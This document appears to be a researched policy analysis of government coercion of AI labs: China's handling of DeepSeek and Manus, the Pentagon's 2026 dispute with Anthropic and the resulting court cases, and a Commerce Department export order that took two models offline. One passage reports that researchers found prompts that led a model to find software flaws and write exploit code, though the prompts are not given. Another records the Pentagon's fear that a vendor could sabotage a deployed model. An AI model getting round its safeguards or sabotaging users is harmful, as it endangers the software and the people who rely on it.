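Investors had reason to doubt that the change would last. *China's economic pledge stoked investor euphoria* (Chandler, 2022) reported within days that analysts were asking whether Xi had really given up the campaign, and the newsletter Sinocism said the change might be a "calibration" rather than a real shift. Liu's promise of predictable regulation was not binding, because the officials who made it could withdraw it. The 2025 law is a stronger promise on paper, but its value to investors depends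 on whether a Chinese court would ever enforce it against the party, much as the value of Parliament's veto depended on who sat in Parliament.

### How Beijing handles its AI labs

China has not nationalized a frontier AI lab, and The Cairo Review argues that it has little need to. Companies must register their models with the government, which can also steer them through data rules, cybersecurity reviews, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. A formal takeover could drive away the best researchers and slow the lab down. In this view, Beijing holds back because it already has most of the control it wants and because officials could not run a lab as well as its founders do. The journal says this might change if, for example, a lab became indispensable while resisting guidance, a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or labs used offshore computing or foreign capital in ways that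 Beijing found unacceptable.

DeepSeek's 2026 fundraising gives a rare look at the terms on which the state invests. In June the company raised about 50 billion yuan, its first outside money, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion. Liang, its founder, was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan, though many had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages (The Business Times, *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026).

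A second DeepSeek funding round in the autumn raised nearly $16 billion. Its investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records list the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom as investors, along with Tencent and several private funds.

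The Chinese state got a board seat at ByteDance with a 1% stake in a subsidiary. State-backed investors put large sums into DeepSeek, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the vehicle that held outsiders' money, at least in the first round. Beijing could still give Liang instructions through other channels, so the ownership terms are weak evidence of who would win a serious disagreement. But they suggest that even in China, a founder can bargain over terms when the state badly wants his work.

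Beijing has been much less accommodating about people and technology leaving the country. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The government has published no such rule, so it is hard to know how many people it affects or how strictly officials enforce it.

The Manus case is far better documented. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research and coding by itself. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, laid off its Chinese staff and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

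Chinese authorities began investigating almost at once, and in the spring of 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the two companies to undo the deal. Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11 Manus announced it would become independent again and delete some users' data going back to the day of the purchase.

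Investors in startups earn most of their money by selling the company or listing its shares, so a state that can cancel a sale takes away part of what they paid for, even if it leaves the company alone. Beijing cancelled Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus had its headquarters abroad and Meta said the deal was lawful. If officials had greatly feared losing foreign investment, they would have had good reason to allow the sale. They seem to have cared more about keeping Chinese AI talent and technology out of American hands. The order also did not cut Manus off from funding. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Manus had raised $500 million by October.

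### A state that can pay for itself

A government that already provides most of the capital has less to lose when private investors leave, as the repeated model predicts. State-backed investors supplied nearly four-fifths of China's private equity commitments at the height of the crackdown, which may partly explain why officials tolerated investors' losses for so long. The private investment that Beijing lost was also in industries it valued less. The crackdown fell mainly on shopping, ride-hailing, lending and tutoring, while Xi has urged financiers to invest in "hard technology", such as chips and AI.

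But officials became milder toward private companies at home as state money's share rose from 79% to more than 90%, which suggests that state money was not the main thing that freed them to be harsh. Over the same years growth slowed and AI became a national priority, so officials needed the companies more even as they needed outside investors less. The state could replace the investors' money more easily than it could replace Liang and his researchers, so restraint in China seems to depend on the people who do the work. The state can keep those people at home by blocking sales and discouraging travel, which is easier than treating every investor well.

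The sums invested are also smaller than in the United States. DeepSeek's two funding rounds total about $23 billion, roughly a sixth of what Anthropic has raised, so Beijing could probably do without private investors more easily than Washington could.

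## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic change the terms on which it sold its AI model Claude, and punished the company when it refused. Unlike Alibaba, Anthropic could take the government to court. It had also just raised about $30 billion from investors, who then had to decide whether a lab in open conflict with its own government was still worth backing.

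### A contract with two exclusions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it by itself.

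In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the memo gave them 180 days.

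The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits when it wanted the product and later tried to remove them, which looks like time inconsistency. But the government had become the dependent side, so this was not the obsolescing bargain that oil companies face. Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders realizing how indispensable Anthropic was and that they could lose access to it.

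### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, argued that the law and the military's commanders should decide how the armed forces use a tool, not the company that sells it. He also thought nobody could write all the exceptions in advance. In one scenario he described to Pirate Wires, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. He then asked about a hypersonic missile barrage that leaves 90 seconds to respond, and expected to have to imagine every future war this way.

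Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He was interested in autonomy because the administration was planning Golden Dome, a missile defense program that would put weapons in space. The administration also wanted to give more independence to swarms of drones and underwater vehicles because China could do the same. Michael told the Associated Press that he needed "a reliable, steady partner".

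In his formal case, a four-page memo dated March 2, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" run by a hostile company. An earlier episode seemed to support this. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, the Pentagon heard that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, reportedly while speaking to Palantir, the contractor that supplied it. Michael concluded that Anthropic might one day make its software stop working.

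Officials could also point out that in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

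### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things existing law never anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. The company also said that dropping the two limits would defeat the purpose for which its founders created it.

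Anthropic responded to the fear of sabotage by explaining how the military runs Claude. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two exclusions existed only in a contract. The CDC's trouble came from using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

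Amodei denied that anyone at Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir beyond routine conversations. Before the Pentagon acted, he told it that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used Claude in that operation. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that he also said the military could use Claude to automate missile defense, which covers Michael's second scenario. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

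The two sides were close on particular uses, and the Pentagon said it had no plans to cross either of Anthropic's lines. They disagreed about who would decide doubtful cases. Under Anthropic's terms, a commander unsure whether a use was allowed risked breaking a contract with a supplier the military relied on, while the Pentagon's terms required Anthropic to trust the government's reading of the law.

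### The ultimatum and the orders

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said his many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until the end of February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

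Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went much further, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The R Street Institute, citing Axios, notes that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted this. A person familiar with the talks said the terms would have let the government collect and analyze Americans' location data, browsing history and financial information.

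Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It soon had to amend the deal, and Sam Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI could enforce its terms only by ending the contract. Anthropic had assumed that it was also free to end its own contract.

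Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The letter that reached Anthropic on March 4 was much narrower than his post. Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act allows

President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act on AI companies, but only to demand information. Hegseth was probably threatening Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two powers in it. The first would require Anthropic to fill military orders before others. Agencies use this power routinely, and nobody in the dispute challenged it. The second, the allocation power, lets the president make a company accept a contract and lets him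 allocate its materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The government has hardly used this power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

Whether the Act would have worked depends on what the Pentagon demanded. It might have demanded the existing Claude without the two clauses in the contract. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the law's broad wording about conditions supports that argument. Anthropic could argue that its limits were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the allocation power favors the government here, though not decisively.

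The other possibility was that the Pentagon would demand a modified Claude. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Anthropic trains some of Claude's limits into the model, so removing them could require more training and would produce a new model. The Act does not clearly let the government order a company to make something it does not already make. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and courts are skeptical when agencies claim broad powers under unclear laws.

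The government could have replied that retraining a model might qualify as a service, because the Act counts the development of a critical technology as one. Its position would also have been stronger than the FBI's in 2015 and 2016, when the bureau tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders that gave no power over production, and one judge refused its request. But forced retraining would raise a free speech question that no court has settled, which is whether a company expresses its own views when it decides how its model behaves.

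Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, and that he expected the government to lose if it tried (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Since disobeying an order is a crime, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge to suspend the order within days.

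Forced retraining would also have depended on Anthropic's researchers. Some might have quit or done the work badly, and the Pentagon could not easily have checked its quality. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly weaken its model, it would have gained little by ordering the company to build a new one against its will.

### Indispensable and dangerous

Critics found Hegseth's two threats inconsistent, because an order under the Defense Production Act treats a product as essential to national defense, while a supply-chain-risk designation treats it as a danger. The R Street Institute concluded that neither threat came from a genuine assessment, since the administration held both positions in the same week. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, drew a similar conclusion in August.

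Critics overstate the conflict between the two ideas. An army can depend heavily on a supplier it doesn't trust, and the dependence makes the lack of trust dangerous. A government in that position might sensibly try to secure the supply first and, if it couldn't, remove the product from its systems. This reasoning defends a decision to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes uniforms for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth demanded in his post. It also fits poorly with the military's continued use of Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after the post.

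Hegseth's post did not mention the Defense Production Act, and the California court's account of the facts does not explain why he dropped it. There are several plausible reasons. It was legally doubtful that the Act covered the most valuable demand, a retrained model. xAI had already signed a contract for classified work, and OpenAI signed one on the day the deadline passed. Trump's six-month phase-out, backed by the threat of prosecution, also kept Claude available while the military switched. Hegseth may also have meant the Act only as a threat. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observes that just having such a power available can be enough to get results. Fear of upsetting investors could also have played a part, but no evidence supports this.

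### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can exclude the company from | National security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
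| Warning to the company | The law does not require it | Required first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Emergency request | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Final ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Lin's March injunction blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude, but it could not punish other companies for using it. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

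In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She found the evidence for the risk weak. Michael wrote his memo after both social media posts, and the government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of what the company had told the press. She noted that the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same limits were in place, and punished Anthropic the day after Amodei publicly criticized the Pentagon's demands.

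The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech. But he pointed out that the company had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept trying to expand the relationship anyway. In his account, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

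Timing cannot settle this disagreement, because Amodei both refused the term and criticized it in one statement on February 26. Judge Lin therefore relied on the insults in the two posts and on the memo's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Katsas thought such rhetoric is seldom useful for judging whether an official action is lawful.

The judges in Washington also disagreed over the word "manipulate." The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its use. Katsas read "manipulate" as skillful control, with or without bad intentions, and held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains limits into a new version of Claude. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but that didn't help its case because the military will keep needing new versions. Judge Karen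 LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words describe hostile and deceptive acts, so the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It reads the decision as turning a protection against foreign spies into a way to pressure suppliers over ordinary license terms. For an AI lab's investors, the most lasting result of the dispute so far is that any limit a lab trains into its models could now expose it to exclusion from defense work.

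On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

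Anthropic got slower and less complete protection than the steel companies, which got their mills back after 55 days. But Anthropic needed only 27 days from Hegseth's post to win an order against the most dangerous threat, the ban on doing business with military contractors. The ban was so dangerous because Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of the data centers that Anthropic uses, and at least Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts.

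### How investors reacted

Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors by early March, about half of it in February, at a valuation of $380 billion. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* illustrated the risk to that money with Nvidia, which sells chips to both the US military and Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced Nvidia to stop supplying Anthropic. Axios added that venture capitalists used to avoid startups that dealt closely with the government because they found politics and procurement too unpredictable.

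Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, but a contract on the trading site Ventuals tracked its possible value at a future listing. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, the implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the announcement and returned to about $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, a betting site, the chance that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%.

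The fall of about 14% is similar to the drop in Alibaba's shares when its antitrust investigation began, but Alibaba's shares did not recover within two days. In the earlier illustration, where investors expect to triple their money, a 14% loss corresponds to a 16% chance of a seizure that destroys half their stake. Those investors would have kept investing until the chance reached 76%. The estimate is rough, because few people trade such contracts and the war with Iran began the same weekend. Still, it suggests why the bad news, even at its worst, need not have stopped anyone from investing.

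*Mantic Monday* offers two reasons for the recovery. Traders gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court, and they may have expected it to be much narrower than Hegseth's post even if it did survive. They were right about the scope but overconfident about the law, since the D.C. Circuit has upheld one of the two designations.

Prices had therefore recovered partly because traders expected judges to protect the company. So the market's reaction is a poor measure of how investors would respond to a government that no court could stop.

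Reuters reported in early March that several investors were urging Anthropic's executives to calm the dispute, and that some had also contacted people in the Trump administration. Few did anything in public. Duffy criticized the silence of major investors, and of contractors such as Lockheed, Palantir and Amazon, as acquiescence. A small group that included the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation did support a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but these are investors with explicit social aims.

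Industry groups were bolder. Four trade associations, among them TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, told the courts that agencies and companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The R Street Institute argued that investment in frontier AI depends on the assumption that the government will honor contracts and not expropriate assets, and that investors would now have to price in doubt about both. It predicted that companies would spend more on political favor and that some investments would never happen. This may be true, but nobody can observe them, and the investments that did happen were enormous.

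### What customers did

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of orders could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with questions and fears. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and use other models. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

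Most of Anthropic's business came from outside the Pentagon, and the data firm PitchBook reported that its revenue from business customers kept growing after the designation. Several Fortune 500 companies told reporters that they were changing nothing, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*, and a Google vice president of engineering said the same. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. The corporate spending company Ramp found a surge in the share of businesses choosing Anthropic over OpenAI for their first AI contract, and its lead economist called Anthropic "the new default for businesses".

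Consumers reacted even more strongly. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and it became the most downloaded AI app in Apple's store in over 20 countries. Some were rewarding Anthropic for its stand, though others may just have heard of it for the first time.

Investors also kept funding Anthropic after the president's order. It raised another large round in May, and by the time it filed to sell shares to the public in October, it had raised about $141 billion. More than half of that seems to have arrived after the order, though this share may be overstated because Axios's March figure counted only venture capital investors.

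The orders may still have hurt Anthropic. Its revenue was surging because its products were improving and companies were buying more AI, and that growth could hide a large loss. If sales grew by 50% but would have grown by 60% without the dispute, investors would still see a company worth much more than before. Comparing Anthropic's valuation with those of OpenAI and other labs could help estimate the loss, but the dispute also affected OpenAI, which won the contract, and alarmed investors in the whole industry. The injunction also limited the harm from March 26 on. The evidence shows that investors were willing to fund a lab under attack during a boom, while a judge blocked the most harmful measures, but not how much more they would have paid without the attack.

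### Why the government went no further

The government took away Anthropic's federal sales and tried for a few weeks to cut the company off from every military contractor. It threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, but never to take the owners' shares. This was coercion short of seizure, although the contractor ban, if applied as Hegseth wrote it, could have destroyed more of the owners' wealth than many nationalizations do.

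Investors lost perhaps $75 billion on paper for a day or two and kept investing. Because the dispute did so little lasting damage, it didn't test whether a large loss of investment would make officials retreat. Hegseth posted his ban on contractors weeks after Anthropic had raised $30 billion, and he denied the company's request for reconsideration on June 3, after months of warnings from the industry. Any worry officials had about AI investment did not stop them from choosing the harsher course.

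The government did soften its position in two ways. The March letter was narrower than Hegseth's post, most likely because neither statute allows the Pentagon to ban all business with a company. In April relations warmed after Anthropic offered government partners early access to Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it, and Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House. The government changed course because of legal limits in the first case and the model's usefulness in the second, not because of investors.

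Courts explain more of the government's restraint than fear of losing investment does. Judge Lin's injunction in California lifted the ban that investors had most reason to fear. Legal protection was weaker in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's choices during a war.

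The administration also faced some political pressure. Before the deadline, the four senators who led the two parties on military policy and spending asked both sides to keep talking. Former CIA director Michael Hayden, a group of retired officers and a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission later objected to the designation. None of them stopped the designation. The lack of any need for a seizure probably did more to prevent one than this pressure did. The Pentagon had other suppliers within hours, and it could resolve its complaint, that Anthropic had too much influence over a system it used, by no longer using Anthropic.

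A lab's dependence on investors can also help a government coerce it. Hegseth's ban was frightening because Anthropic depends on companies that sell to the military and on investors who dislike political fights, and some of those investors responded by pressing Anthropic to settle. Anthropic was able to refuse because it had just raised $30 billion, but their advice might have been hard to reject if the company had been short of cash. A lab that must raise money next month is much easier to threaten, and the government loses nothing by making the threat if the lab gives in.

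The quick recovery may also have made further coercion seem less risky. An official who feared in February that AI investment would collapse had less reason to fear this by April, and in June the government imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models.

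## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models without a license, and the company switched both off for all customers worldwide. Anthropic's owners kept all their shares and votes. But the company had already filed confidentially to go public, so investor alarm over the order could have cost its owners a great deal.

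### The letter of June 12

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported, based on a copy Bloomberg had seen. The order covered "deemed exports", which happen when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.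 Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to a reporter's post reproduced on Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If this secondhand account is accurate, the rule about foreigners was a way to withdraw the whole product.

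### The security reason

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why or mention cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity was nevertheless the immediate concern. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm or deny this when a House committee asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the decision to the government's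 own evaluation of the risk.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

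The government's worry was still reasonable in one respect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. A small gap in them might have been the first sign of a larger one, though nobody had found a way to defeat them broadly.

### The legal authority

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Officials had fairly regularly used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking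 equipment to China, according to Just Security.

No one had used such an order to control an AI model before, and the legal basis was doubtful. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify the other item. The Commerce Department had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the code. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks this power today. The regulation also concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

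Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the order's weakness was its scope.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, so a single sale to a foreign customer would have received more interagency review than the worldwide ban did.

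Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up the voluntary reviews, had explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

### How long the models were offline

Press accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Bove (2026) put it at two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Sobhan (2026) wrote in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that access had stopped about three weeks earlier. One site reported that Fable 5 had returned on June 18 and later corrected the date. Anthropic's dated announcements show that the controls lasted 18 days and that Fable 5 came back on the nineteenth day.

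| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Lutnick imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets listed US organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the large cloud platforms to follow |

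The organizations on the June 26 list operate or defend critical infrastructure. The State of AI, citing Reuters, reports that there are more than 100 of them. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for other American and foreign partners, which may be why S&P Global called the reversal partial.

According to Lutnick's June 30 letter, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

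Anthropic said its new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Some of this was already happening, as the company had worked with government testers for almost two years.

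### Stopping the product and leaving the shares alone

When President Wilson took over the railways, the government ran them and guaranteed their owners an income. In June 2026, the Commerce Department did not run the AI company or pay it anything. Owners can sometimes claim compensation for a rule that destroys the value of their property, but such a claim would be hard to win over an 18-day restriction that left the company free to sell all its other models.

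A short order can use up much of a model's commercial life. If a model stays at the frontier for only three months, as in jhallard's scenario, 19 days offline is about a fifth of that time. If it stays there for a year, 19 days is 5%. In both cases, Anthropic would lose a smaller share of sales than of time, because customers could switch to its older models.

The government can also undo an order like this with one letter, so officials can wait to see how markets react and lift it if the reaction is bad. Reversing a seizure is harder because officials have to win back the researchers and investors who left. In the earlier illustration, investors who expect a quick reversal keep funding the industry, so the government gains influence and loses almost none of the yearly benefit it gets from private labs. Fear of losing investment should therefore restrain this kind of coercion less than it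 restrains seizure.

The order probably also influenced other labs. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this, though it had received no public order. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

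### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, sells lawyers drafting and case-management tools that rely on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to cancel the order, and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that Legion's contract gave it a right to use Fable 5.

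Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented the company. So no court has ruled on whether the department can control access to an AI model this way, and Lutnick or a successor could use the same theory again. The case also shows that an agency can avoid losing by withdrawing a short order before a judge rules on it, a limit on legal protection that didn't arise with the steel mills.

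Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It had sued the Pentagon in two courts in March, but in June it obeyed the order, sent senior technical staff to Washington and publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Its objection in principle was weaker this time because it had long said that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It complained mainly that the order lacked a fair or transparent process.

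### What investors and analysts made of it

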